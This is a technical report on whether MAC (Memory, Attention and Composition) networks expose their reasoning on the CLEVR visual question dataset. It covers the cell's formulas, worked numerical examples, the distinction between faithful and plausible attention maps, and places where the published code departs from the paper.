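# Whether separating control from memory makes the reasoning steps of MAC networks inspectable

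## The task, attention and what it means to inspect a step

A MAC (Memory, Attention and Composition) network is a neural network that answers a question about an image or a text in a fixed number of steps. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced the design. At every step, the network has a control state, which represents what to do now, and a separate memory state, which holds the result so far. Each step also produces one set of weights over the words of the question and another over the regions of the image, and anyone with access to the network can draw both as maps. Hudson and Manning argue that separating control from memory makes the network more transparent as well as more accurate. Transparency is harder to check than accuracy, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

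### A task with a known solution

Visual question answering means answering an ordinary-language question about a picture. Early systems often got answers right without understanding the picture. A system might answer "snow" to "What covers the ground?" because people tend to ask that question about snowy pictures. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, compared such systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it. They built a dataset, also called CLEVR, with far fewer cues that give away the answer.

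CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-drawn scenes and almost a million questions, which software generated from 90 families of templates. Each scene holds three to ten objects. An object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, rubber or metal, in one of eight colours. The questions relate objects to one another by position (left, right, behind, in front) or by a shared property. Outside knowledge doesn't help answer them. The 28 possible answers are yes and no, the numbers from zero to ten, and the names of the sizes, colours, shapes and materials. A MAC network gives each of these answers a probability and chooses the most probable one.

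The question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" mentions the cylinder only to identify the right cube, since the scene may contain several cubes. Every CLEVR question comes with a small program that computes the answer from a list of the scene's objects. For this question, the program starts with all the objects, selects the cylinder, finds the objects behind it, selects the cube among them and returns its colour. Anyone inspecting a network's steps can therefore compare them with a worked solution. CLEVR's design also removes much of the ambiguity in wording and labelling found in questions about photographs, as the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) points out.

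Hudson and Manning trained their network only on images, questions and answers, without the programs, so nothing pushed its steps towards those of the program.

Even in CLEVR, a system can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Johnson and colleagues discuss a scene with a grey cylinder and two brown cubes, one of which is behind the cylinder. A system asked for the colour of the cube behind the cylinder can ignore the cylinder, report the colour of either cube, and still answer "brown". They call the shortest version of a question that gives the same answer its effective question, in this case "What color is the cube?" When they tested six systems on questions about an object's properties, errors rose with the length of the effective question, while the length of the original seemed to make no difference, which suggests that systems do take such shortcuts in practice.

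The same six systems performed at about chance level on questions that compare two objects, such as whether the cube is the same size as the sphere, even though one of them used attention over the image. Johnson and colleagues suspected that a system needs an explicit memory to hold one object's properties while it examines another. MAC has such a memory, and Hudson and Manning reported that it answered 98.9% of all CLEVR questions correctly.

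### Attention as a weighted average

Inside a network, words and image regions take the form of vectors, which are just lists of numbers. In Hudson and Manning's main experiments each list has 512 entries. Attention is a way of making one vector out of many. The network first computes a score for each candidate, and training shapes these scores so that useful candidates tend to score higher. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive weights that sum to one:

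$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the words "cube", "behind" and "cylinder" have scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their weights are then about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The network multiplies each word's vector $v_i$ by its weight $w_i$ and adds the results. The sum, $\sum_i w_i v_i$, is a weighted average in which "cylinder" has the largest weight.

This is soft attention. Hard attention would take "cylinder" and drop the other two. The standard training method repeatedly nudges every adjustable number in the direction that reduces the error. With soft attention, it can adjust the scores too, because a small change in the scores makes a small change in the output. Nobody has to label the right place to attend. In a MAC network, soft attention over the words produces the control state, and soft attention over 196 image regions (a 14 by 14 grid) produces the new information that goes into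 the memory state.

An attention map displays the weights $w_i$ but not the vectors $v_i$, though the network uses both. Much of the disagreement about attention maps stems from that omission.

The habit of reading these weights goes back to machine translation. Earlier neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead computed a separate weighted average of the source words for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights as a grid and offered it as a way to "inspect" which source words went with which output words. When their system turned "European Economic Area" into French, the weights for "zone" fell on "Area", skipping two words, as a bilingual reader would expect. The weights for the "l'" of "l'homme"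 covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. These pictures are persuasive because the reader already knows what a good alignment looks like.

### Recurrent states, and words that carry their context

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a state vector at each step. At position $t$ it computes $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the new item, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state and $f$ is a function learned in training. This vector has to hold everything the network will need later, including information about earlier words and any partial results. The information is spread across all the entries, and a single entry need not mean anything by itself. A person could print all the numbers in a 512-entry state and learn almost nothing from them. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues,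 2015) also describes the memory of such a network as "latent and inherently unstable over long timescales". The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with extra cells for holding on to information, reduces the instability, but its state is just as hard to read.

One response was to move the memory out of the state. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a controlling network to a separate table of vectors, which it reads and writes by soft attention. They already made a version of the transparency argument, calling the pattern of reads and writes "usually easier to interpret than the internal state of an RNN", a recurrent neural network. But they were describing a controller without a recurrent state. A recurrent controller can mix information from several steps internally, and this mixing does not appear in the reads and writes.

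Sukhbaatar and colleagues applied soft attention to question answering over short stories. Their model learned from questions and answers alone, whereas the earlier Memory Networks of Jason Weston and colleagues needed labels for the relevant sentences. On stories where the answer depends on two facts, the error rate fell from 62% with one round of reading to about 16% with two. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) then described a network with an external memory that could answer questions about family trees and a map of the London Underground. Hudson and Manning drew on this work but gave each step its own memory state instead of a shared table. They also split the question into a separate instruction for each step, whereas the closely related Dynamic Memory Network uses the whole question.

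MAC still reads the question with ordinary recurrent networks, one running from left to right and the other from right to left, and joins their states at each word to form a contextual word vector. Bahdanau and colleagues had adopted this two-way encoder so that the vector for a word would summarise the words after it as well as those before it. In "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the left-to-right network reaches "cube" after reading "What color is the", and the right-to-left network reaches it after reading "cylinder the behind". The vector at "cube" can therefore encode that this cube is the one behind the cylinder.

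This makes an attention map harder to interpret. Attention weights over such vectors "pertain to the input word in context", as Tutek and Šnajder (2020) note in *Staying True to Your Word*. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the phrase "red car". A component meant to find all cars may put its whole weight on "car" and still find only the red ones, because the vector for "car" already expresses "red". Similarly, a MAC step with all its weight on "cube" might be locating any cube or only the cube behind the cylinder, and the word map would be identical. The encoder makes this possible, but whether trained MAC networks do this is an empirical question.

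### Displayed, plausible, faithful

People who call a network interpretable may mean any of three things: that we can display a quantity inside it, that the display makes sense to a person, or that the display matches what the network did.

Attention weights pass the first test by construction. They are few, they sum to one, and each belongs to a word or image region that a person can recognise. This is an advantage over 512 unlabelled numbers, but it comes from the design and holds even before the network is trained.

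In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the other two terms. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An interpretation can have either one without the other. Suppose a network is answering the question about the cube behind the cylinder, and its image maps highlight the cylinder and then the cube behind it. These maps are very plausible. But if the scene is the one with two brown cubes, the network might have got "brown" from the general appearance of cubes in the picture, with the cylinder step contributing nothing, and the maps would then be unfaithful. A network could also produce a map that looks confused but is faithful, because its reasoning was confused.

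Subramanian and colleagues found a real case in a module network, a network assembled from components that each have a named function. The network correctly judged that the sentence "All the dogs are black" was false for a given picture. Yet the component named "find", which should have located every dog, missed one because it had taken over part of the work of the next component, "filter", which should have kept only the black ones. A person reading the names in order would have misunderstood what each step did, and could not have discovered this from the network's answer, since it was correct.

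Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing the two properties is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is convincing but false. They are equally wary of models that supposedly need no separate explanation, and write that a model being "inherently interpretable" is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". The warning fits MAC well because the case for its transparency rests heavily on its structure.

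They also argue that people cannot verify the claim by looking, because human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, as does human success in using it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly get better at spotting errors, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Even plausibility had rarely been measured when MAC appeared. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had explicitly evaluated whether people find the maps of such multi-step networks meaningful.

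Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring faithfulness against human-provided correct answers, because an explanation of a mistake should show the mistake. Taken strictly, this would exclude comparing MAC's maps with the CLEVR programs, which seems a little too strict. If a network trained without the programs consistently attends to the right intermediate objects in the right order, it would be odd for its maps to have no connection with the computation. This evidence is indirect, though, and can mislead, as the two brown cubes show. A more direct test is to change or erase something the map marks as important and see whether the answer changes. But erasing parts of an input one at a time makes sense only if the parts contribute more or less independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing.

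Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the computation, so it loses information and will fail to match the computation on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. MAC's maps might be a good guide on questions that move from one object to the next but a poor one on questions that involve counting. In this report, a step is inspectable when a person can learn what it did from the displayed quantities, which requires the display to be sufficiently faithful and not just plausible.

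There are three competing views of MAC's attention maps. Hudson and Manning hold that separating control from memory exposes the reasoning, because the question and image can interact only through "interpretable discrete distributions", meaning weights that can be displayed. Sceptics, whose experiments on other networks Tutek and Šnajder review, hold that attention weights need not explain an answer, since one can often alter a trained network's attention weights without changing its answer much. Hu and colleagues hold that steps become readable when each performs a named function, such as finding or comparing, which the uniform MAC cell does not have.

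## How the MAC cell computes an answer

In a MAC network, an input unit turns the question and the image into vectors, a chain of MAC cells processes these vectors for a fixed number of steps, and an output unit chooses the answer. Hudson and Manning used 12 steps in their main experiments. Four steps are nearly enough: *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), a study of word learning that uses the MAC design, reports a test accuracy of 97.9% with four. All the cells share the same learned weights, so the network repeats one kind of calculation with different inputs.

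The formulas below are Hudson and Manning's. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (Marois, Jayram and colleagues, 2018) prints the control and read formulas next to its own simplified version.

Every $W$ is a learned matrix, and every $b$ is a learned vector or single number that the network adds. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so $(1, 2) \odot (3, 4) = (3, 8)$, and $[x, y]$ joins two vectors end to end. Vectors have $d$ entries unless noted, with $d = 512$ in the main experiments. $i$ counts the steps, from 1 to $p$.

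### The input unit

For a question of $S$ words, the input unit looks up a learned vector for each word and runs the two-way LSTM over these vectors to produce the contextual word vectors $cw_1, \dots, cw_S$. It also joins the final states of the left-to-right and right-to-left networks into a vector $q$ with $2d$ entries. Each network has processed every word by its final state, so each half of $q$ draws on the whole question.

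The network then makes a separate version of $q$ for each step:

$$q_i = W_i\, q + b_i$$

$W_i$ is the only matrix here that differs from step to step, and this difference is what distinguishes one step from another. By this formula each step needs 524,800 parameters of its own, or about 6.3 million for 12 steps. That is more than three times the 1.8 million that Marois and colleagues count in the cell's three units combined, so a large share of the network's parameters is used to turn one question into 12 different prompts.

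The image first passes through ResNet-101, a network already trained on photographs, whose weights stay fixed. Two trainable layers then convert its output into one vector $k_{h,w}$ for each of the 196 regions, where $h$ is the row and $w$ the column. These vectors form the knowledge base.

### The control unit

The control unit produces the control state $c_i$ in four lines. It starts from a learned vector $c_0$.

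$$cq_i = W_{cq}[c_{i-1}, q_i] + b_{cq}$$

$$ca_{i,s} = W_{ca}(cq_i \odot cw_s) + b_{ca}$$

$$cv_{i,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s(ca_{i,s})$$

$$c_i = \sum_{s} cv_{i,s}\, cw_s$$

The first line combines the previous control state with the question vector for this step. The second scores each word $s$ by multiplying its contextual vector by $cq_i$ entry by entry and taking a learned weighted sum of the results. Each score is a single number because $W_{ca}$ has one row. The third line applies softmax across the words to produce the weights $cv_{i,s}$, which are the word map. The last line uses those weights to average the contextual word vectors.

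The cell uses $c_i$ as the instruction instead of $cq_i$ because $c_i$ has to be an average of the question's word vectors, whereas $cq_i$ could be any vector. Hudson and Manning describe this as a restriction on which operations the cell can represent, and add that it "may also improve the MAC cell transparency".

An average loses the order of the words in it. Half "ball" and half "left" could stand for "the ball to the left of it" or "to the left of the ball", and the word map does not distinguish them. *IMoRe* (2025), a paper on answering questions about human motion, makes the more general point that soft attention over question words "introduces ambiguity and variability in operation at each reasoning step".

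### The read unit

The read unit identifies which regions of the image are relevant to the current step, using the new control state and the memory state from the previous step, $m_{i-1}$. The first memory state, $m_0$, is again a learned vector.

$$I_{i,h,w} = (W_m m_{i-1} + b_m) \odot (W_k k_{h,w} + b_k)$$

$$I'_{i,h,w} = W_{I'}[I_{i,h,w}, k_{h,w}] + b_{I'}$$

$$ra_{i,h,w} = W_{ra}(c_i \odot I'_{i,h,w}) + b_{ra}$$

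$$rv_{i,h,w} = \operatorname{softmax}_{h,w}(ra_{i,h,w})$$

$$r_i = \sum_{h,w} rv_{i,h,w}\, k_{h,w}$$

The first line multiplies each region by the memory, so a region can stand out because of what an earlier step found. The second line joins the region's own vector to that product. Hudson and Manning included it because some questions need facts unrelated to the previous result, such as how many things are either cubes or red. The third line scores the second line's output against the control state. Softmax turns the scores into the region map $rv_i$, and the retrieved vector $r_i$ is the average of the regions, weighted by that map.

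These five lines look more complicated than they are. Once the control and memory states are given, every operation before the softmax is linear in $k_{h,w}$, so the score reduces to

$$ra_{i,h,w} = u_i \cdot k_{h,w} + \text{constant}$$

where the vector $u_i$ depends on $c_i$ and $m_{i-1}$ but is the same for all regions. It works like a description of the thing to look for, and the network compares each region with it.

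This also explains why the first line multiplies the memory with each region. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax. If the unit added the memory to each region instead, every score would shift by the same amount, and the memory would have no effect on the map.

### The write unit

The write unit combines the retrieved vector with the old memory:

$$m_i^{info} = W[r_i, m_{i-1}] + b$$

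In the basic version of the cell, this is the new memory state $m_i$. It helps to split $W$ into a part $A$ that acts on the retrieved vector and a part $B$ that acts on the old memory, so that $m_i = A r_i + B m_{i-1} + b$. Applying this formula repeatedly gives

$$m_i = B^i m_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} B^{\,i-j}(A r_j + b)$$

The memory state is therefore a blend of everything retrieved so far. How much of the result from step 2 remains at step 9 depends on the effect of seven multiplications by $B$, and the attention maps don't show $B$. Marois and colleagues removed this carry-over in their simplified cell, where $m_i$ depends directly only on $r_i$, and earlier results affect it only by influencing the region map. The simplified cell scored 95.3% on CLEVR, compared with 96.2% for their own implementation of the full MAC.

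Hudson and Manning offer two optional additions. One is self-attention, which lets a step fetch the result of any earlier step:

$$sa_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(W(c_i \odot c_j) + b\big)$$

$$m_i^{sa} = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} sa_{i,j}\, m_j$$

$$m'_i = W_s m_i^{sa} + W_p m_i^{info} + b$$

The network computes the weights $sa_{i,j}$ by comparing the current control state with earlier ones, and uses them to average the memory states. This averaging is meant for questions whose solution has branches. For example, to compare the colour of the ball left of the cube with that of the cylinder behind the sphere, a network has to find one object, store it, find the other, and then retrieve the first.

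The other addition is a gate, which can skip a step:

$$c'_i = W c_i + b$$

$$m_i = \sigma(c'_i)\, m_{i-1} + (1 - \sigma(c'_i))\, m'_i$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $c'_i$ is 2, then $\sigma(c'_i)$ is about 0.88, and the new memory state is 88% old memory and 12% new candidate. Without self-attention, the candidate $m'_i$ is $m_i^{info}$. On CLEVR, the basic cell does almost as well without self-attention or the gate.

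### The output unit

After the last step, the output unit joins the final memory state to the question vector and passes them through a classifier with two layers:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_2\, f(W_1[q, m_p] + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

$f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Hudson and Manning feed in the question again because parts of it have no counterpart in the image. If the final memory describes a small red rubber ball, the answer could be "red" or "rubber", depending on the question.

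### Two steps with numbers

Suppose a picture shows, from left to right, a red ball, a blue cube and a green ball, and the question is "What colour is the ball left of the cube?" To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each object as one region, ignore all the words except "ball", "left" and "cube", set every $b$ to zero, and use vectors with five entries. We also give the entries convenient meanings, which they would not have in a trained network.

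| Vector | ball | cube | place 1 | place 2 | place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word "ball" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word "left" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Word "cube" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Step 1, control.** Let the scores for "ball", "left" and "cube" be 0, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 20.1, which add up to 22.1, so the weights are 0.045, 0.045 and 0.909. The control state is the average of the three word vectors under these weights:

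$$c_1 = (0.045,\ 0.909,\ 0.045,\ 0.045,\ 0.045)$$

**Step 1, read.** Let the starting memory be all zeros, so its product with each region is also zero. Choose $W_{I'}$ so that $I'$ takes its "ball" and "cube" entries from the region itself and its three place entries from the product with the memory. Each ball then has $I' = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and the cube has $I' = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. If every entry of $W_{ra}$ is 4, the cube scores $4 \times 0.909 = 3.64$ and each ball scores $4 \times 0.045 = 0.18$. Softmax gives the cube a weight of 0.94 and each ball 0.03.

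**Step 1, write.** The retrieved vector is the average of the regions under this map. Let the write unit copy it unchanged:

$$m_1 = r_1 = (0.06,\ 0.94,\ 0.03,\ 0.94,\ 0.03)$$

The memory now holds something very like the cube, including the fact that it is at place 2.

**Step 2, control.** Let the scores be 3 for "ball", 3 for "left" and 0 for "cube". The weights are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, which gives

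$$c_2 = (0.488,\ 0.024,\ 0.488,\ 0.488,\ 0.488)$$

**Step 2, read.** Now the memory matters. Choose $W_m$ so that it converts a remembered place into the places to the left of it: place 2 becomes place 1, and place 3 becomes places 1 and 2. Applied to $m_1$, it gives 0.97 for place 1, 0.03 for place 2 and 0 for place 3. Multiplying this with the regions leaves the red ball with 0.97, the cube with 0.03 and the green ball with nothing. The scores are

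- red ball: $4 \times (0.488 + 0.488 \times 0.97) = 3.84$
- blue cube: $4 \times (0.024 + 0.488 \times 0.03) = 0.16$
- green ball: $4 \times 0.488 = 1.95$

and softmax completes the maps:

| Step | "ball" | "left" | "cube" | Red ball | Blue cube | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The green ball keeps some weight because it is still a ball. In a full-sized network, the retrieved vector would also contain the red ball's colour, and the output unit could answer "red".

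Erasing the memory before step 2 greatly changes the region map but leaves the word map for that step unchanged. In the region map, the two balls then tie at 0.46 each, with 0.07 for the cube, because the read unit has no information about where the cube was.

### A plan made before looking at the picture

That last result holds for every MAC network with these formulas. The control unit takes in $q_i$, the contextual word vectors and the previous control state, none of which contains information from the image. Since $c_0$ is the same for all questions, $c_1$ depends only on the question, and so does every later control state. A MAC network could therefore compute all 12 word maps before receiving the image.

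If the example image is mirrored so that the green ball is on the left, the word maps stay exactly the same, the second region map moves to the green ball, and the answer becomes "green". Anyone with a trained network can repeat this test by asking the same question about two images.

The gate and the self-attention weights also do not depend on the image, because the network computes both from control states. Hudson and Manning say the gate adjusts the length of the reasoning process to the question. This is literally true, because the gate responds only to the question and cannot shorten the process when an early step happens to find the answer.

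A change in the word map is therefore not a reaction to something the network has found in the image. In one of their examples, Hudson and Manning write that after step 1 has found a blue block, "the control unit realizes it should now look for" the sphere in front of it. But the control unit receives no information about whether step 1 found the block, and it would have moved on to the sphere either way.

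The control states can therefore reasonably be read as a plan, but one without conditional branches. Hudson and Manning compare the cell to a conventional computer, which fetches an instruction, retrieves the data it calls for and executes it. Unlike a conventional computer, though, a MAC network can't jump to a different instruction depending on the data. Suppose the example's picture had a third ball in place of the cube. In step 1, all three objects would get the same score and a weight of one third each, because softmax weights always sum to one, even when nothing matches. Step 2 would still look for a ball, but to the left of an average of the three objects.

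Only the place where the network looks can adapt. The instruction "ball, left" leads to a different region depending on what the memory holds, and a question of the form "the X left of the Y behind the Z" requires nothing more. CLEVR's own programs have no "if" either, since the question alone determines the list of operations, so a fixed plan is no handicap on CLEVR. It would be a handicap for a question such as "If there is a cube, what colour is it, and if not, how many balls are there?" A MAC network would have to carry out both halves and use the output unit to select between them.

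Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering*, built a version without this restriction. It answers questions about short stories, and its control unit also receives the previous memory state:

$$cq_i = W[c_{i-1}, q_i, m_{i-1}] + b$$

The control unit has access to the memory so that it can use information from the story as well as the question. To answer "What is Jessica afraid of?", for example, the network has to find out that Jessica is a mouse and then what mice are afraid of. Removing the control unit's access to the memory caused a "steep drop" in performance.

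Multi-step questions don't necessarily need a plan that can react. At least in principle, a fixed plan of "Jessica", then "afraid", would work for the Jessica question if the read unit used "mouse" from the memory in the second step. But the read unit that Selvakumar and colleagues print adds the memory to each word of the story, where the original multiplies. As their formulas stand, with no nonlinear function in between, that addition shifts all the scores equally and softmax cancels it. The memory could then influence what the network reads next only through the control unit, so one would expect a steep drop from removing that influence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the original design.

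A fixed plan helps a person inspecting the network trace errors. The image plays no part in the word maps, so if one is wrong, the fault lies in how the network handled the question. For the same reason, a correct word map is no evidence that the network found anything in the image.

### Where the published code differs

In the formulas, each control state depends on the previous one. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (Kim and Lee, 2019) reports that the official implementation omits this link, and cites its settings file, args.txt, as evidence. The paper's own summary of MAC computes the word scores from only the question and the step number.

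The code largely supports them. In *mac cell*, a third party's copy of the cell's code, the control function receives the previous control state but ignores it unless a switch called controlFeedPrev, which is off by default, is turned on. With it on, the function still passes along the previous $cq$ vector, from before the word attention, unless a second switch selects the control state instead. A third switch adds the current question vector. All three must be on to reproduce the formula for $cq_i$ given above.

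The guide to Hudson and Manning's code, *Compostional Attention Networks for Real-World Reasoning* (2018), suggests that the standard control unit is recurrent. Its standard training command uses args.txt, and it describes an alternative file, args2, as using "a non-recurrent variant of the control unit that converges faster", which would be an odd description if the standard version were non-recurrent too. Kim and Lee's contrary evidence probably counts for more than this one-line label because they looked at the settings themselves, but neither source establishes which version produced the published results. Anyone inspecting a particular MAC network would need to check its settings to see whether its control unit is recurrent.

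The link between steps affects what "plan" means, because it lets step 5's instruction depend on step 4's. Without the link, the network computes each instruction from only the question and a step number, so it could compute them all at once. Any sensible order among them then comes from training, which adjusts all the step matrices together. In both versions, the control function has no access to the memory or the image, so the instructions are independent of the image in the code as well as in the paper.

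The gate also differs between the printed formula and the code, which could badly mislead someone reading its value off a display. In the formula, the gate value is the share of old memory that the cell keeps, but in the code it is the share of new memory that the cell lets in. A value of 0.9 therefore means keeping 90% of the old memory in the formula and 10% in the code. Hudson and Manning say that starting the gate's bias at −1 favours keeping the old memory, which fits the code, whereas in the formula a lower bias favours the new memory. By default, the code also computes a separate gate value for each of the 512 entries of the memory, while the formula has a single number for the whole step.

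Finally, the code applies nonlinear functions at several points in the control and read units where the printed formulas have none. The read unit reduces exactly to a single vector $u_i$ under the formulas, but this reduction is only a rough guide to a network trained with the code.

### What can be displayed

At each step, the program records the four quantities that a person can read more or less directly, unlike the unlabelled entries of the control and memory states.

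| Quantity | Size at each step | Depends on | What a value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word map, $cv_i$ | one weight per word | question | share of that word's contextual vector in the control state |
| Region map, $rv_i$ | 196 weights | question and image | share of that region in the retrieved vector |
| Self-attention, $sa_i$ (optional) | one weight per earlier step | question | share of that step's memory state in the fetched average |
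| Gate (optional) | one number, or 512 in the code's default | question | share of old memory kept, or of new memory admitted in the code |
| Control state, $c_i$ | 512 entries | question | no direct reading |
| Memory state, $m_i$ | 512 entries | question and image | no direct reading |

The control state is easier to interpret than the memory state because it is exactly the average that the word map describes. A person who knew what each contextual word vector stood for would therefore know what the control state stood for. The region map describes the retrieved vector $r_i$ in the same way, but the write unit then multiplies $r_i$ by one matrix and adds the old memory multiplied by another to produce $m_i$. In the worked example, the memory after step 1 was easy to read only because the write unit copied $r_1$ unchanged, which training does not require it to do.

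## The case that the separation exposes the reasoning

The two matrices in the write unit make the memory state hard to read, but they are the same for every question, which supports Hudson and Manning's argument that the question can influence what enters the memory only through attention maps and gates. Many other networks, among which they count the Dynamic Memory Network, add, multiply or join the question and image vectors, which makes the two contributions hard to tell apart. They see FiLM, a 2017 network by Ethan Perez and colleagues, as closer to MAC because it uses the question only to rescale and shift the image features. But FiLM treats every region alike, so it produces no attention map over the image.

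### The question reaches the memory only through the maps

Take the basic write unit, without self-attention or a gate. Its memory state is a sum over everything retrieved so far. Writing out each retrieved vector as a weighted average of the regions gives the final memory state after $p$ steps:

$$m_p = m_{\text{fixed}} + \sum_{h,w}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p} rv_{j,h,w}\, B^{\,p-j} A\Big)\, k_{h,w}$$

Here $m_{\text{fixed}} = B^p m_0 + \sum_j B^{\,p-j} b$ is the part that is the same for all inputs. Training also fixes $A$ and $B$, and the region vectors $k_{h,w}$ come from the image alone. The question can therefore change only the weights $rv_{j,h,w}$.

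Someone with the trained weights, the image and the region maps from every step could compute the final memory without knowing the question. Two questions about the same image that produce identical region maps at every step therefore leave identical memories. "What colour is the ball left of the cube?" and "What material is the ball left of the cube?" might well be such a pair. The network can still answer them differently because the output unit also receives the question.

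The formula also lets us divide the final memory exactly into contributions from each step. Suppose $A$ leaves vectors unchanged and $B$ halves them. After three steps, the memory is $r_3 + \tfrac{1}{2} r_2 + \tfrac{1}{4} r_1$ plus the fixed part. If the second region map gave a red cylinder a weight of 0.8, that step contributed 0.4 times the cylinder's vector. An LSTM's memory can't be divided exactly in this way because the LSTM applies a nonlinear function at every step. The MAC network's maps also depend nonlinearly on the image, the question and the memory, so the network as a whole isn't linear. But once the maps are known, computing the final memory takes only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

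This supports the designers' view, but it also narrows what a "reasoning operation" can be. In the basic cell, the control state can change which regions the network attends to, but not what it takes from them. If the instruction is "colour", the write unit can't keep the ball's colour and drop its material. It also can't check whether two objects match, because it only adds. For "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", the comparison has to happen either in the read unit, where the memory multiplies each region, or in the output unit. A comparison in the read unit would affect a region map, but one in the output unit wouldn't show up in any map.

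The argument is also about exact attention weights, but a person looking at an attention map sees only shades. Moving 1% of the total weight from one region to another changes the retrieved vector by 1% of the difference between those regions' vectors. That change is usually small, but the matrices can magnify it, so two sets of maps that look alike may not produce equivalent memories.

### Whether the code preserves the argument

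The derivation would fail if one of the code's extra nonlinear functions were in the wrong place. In *mac cell*, they act inside the control unit and on the scores in the read unit, so they affect the maps but not the averaging that follows. The read function uses processed versions of the region vectors for scoring but averages the originals. The write function is linear, like the printed formula, except for two optional nonlinear functions. The configuration file in the same copy of the code, on Hugging Face, sets both to none by default.

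The training settings in the Hugging Face copy keep those defaults and turn on neither self-attention nor the gate. Training uses dropout, which randomly zeroes some entries of the vectors, but the copy's main model file disables it when the network answers test questions. On this evidence, the derivation holds for the code's basic cell as well as the printed one. The copy belongs to another group's project and has some settings of its own, so it doesn't prove how Hudson and Manning configured their published runs.

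The argument depends on three options staying off, as they are by default. One merges the question into the region vectors before the first step, another starts the memory from the question vector, and the third joins the control state directly to the memory. With any of them on, the network would still produce the same kinds of maps, but its memory could contain information from the question that had never passed through a map.

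The optional gate also weakens the argument. It depends on the question, so two questions can produce identical region maps but different memories. Self-attention has the same effect. Hudson and Manning allow for this by including gates in their claim, and recording the gates and self-attention weights along with the maps still gives a complete record. A person can easily understand a single gate value in that record, but not the 512 that the code uses by default. Those 512 multipliers are computed from the question, which comes rather close to the mixing by multiplication that Hudson and Manning criticise in other networks.

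### The maps Hudson and Manning show

A complete record is useful only if people can understand it, and the evidence that they can consists of examples. In one, the network attends first to a green ball, then to a red cylinder on its left, and finally to a yellow cylinder, which the question identifies only through the other two objects. At the second step, it does not attend to the other red rubber objects in the scene. Hudson and Manning's plain-language introduction to MAC gives a similar example. The question is about the material of a yellow thing to the right of a small cube, which is itself in front of a green object. The attention maps highlight a green block, then a purple cube, then a yellow cylinder, but not the other small cubes, and the network correctly answers "rubber".

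In examples like these, the network tends to work backwards from the end of the question. This order makes sense for CLEVR questions, because the object that needs no further identification comes last in English. The programs used to generate the questions start from the same object. If the order is typical, MAC learned it from answers alone. This is probably the best observational evidence for the designers' view that the separation exposes the reasoning.

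The distractors make the sequence of maps more impressive, but they don't settle whether the second step depended on the first. Each region's vector contains information about its surroundings, since by default the two trainable image layers each combine a 3 by 3 patch of regions. The vector for a red cylinder might therefore encode a green ball nearby on its right. If the contextual word vectors encoded the same relation, the read unit could pick out the correct cylinder without using the memory, and the sequence of maps would look the same.

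Other examples involve counting and logic. The first steps attend to words such as "many" and "or", and later ones to the objects. One network correctly counts the objects in two overlapping groups without counting any twice. Hudson and Manning think the early attention to "many" gives the model information about the operation it has to perform. This reading is natural, but the cell has few ways to pass that information on. In the basic version, attending to "many" at step 1 can affect the memory only by changing the first region map. It can affect the next control state only if the control unit is recurrent. Every later step also has its own version of the whole question, so it doesn't need step 1 to indicate that the task is to count.

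Region maps are also less informative about counting than about finding. Their weights sum to one, so three identical cubes with a third of the weight each produce the same average as one cube with all of it, apart from any information about position. The network could still infer the number of cubes from the weight left on the background. Suppose each cube fills one of the 196 regions and scores 5 points higher than the background. The cubes' total weight is 0.43 for one cube, 0.60 for two, 0.70 for three and 0.76 for four. Each additional cube adds less to the total, and a half-hidden cube with a lower score would add less than a fully visible one.

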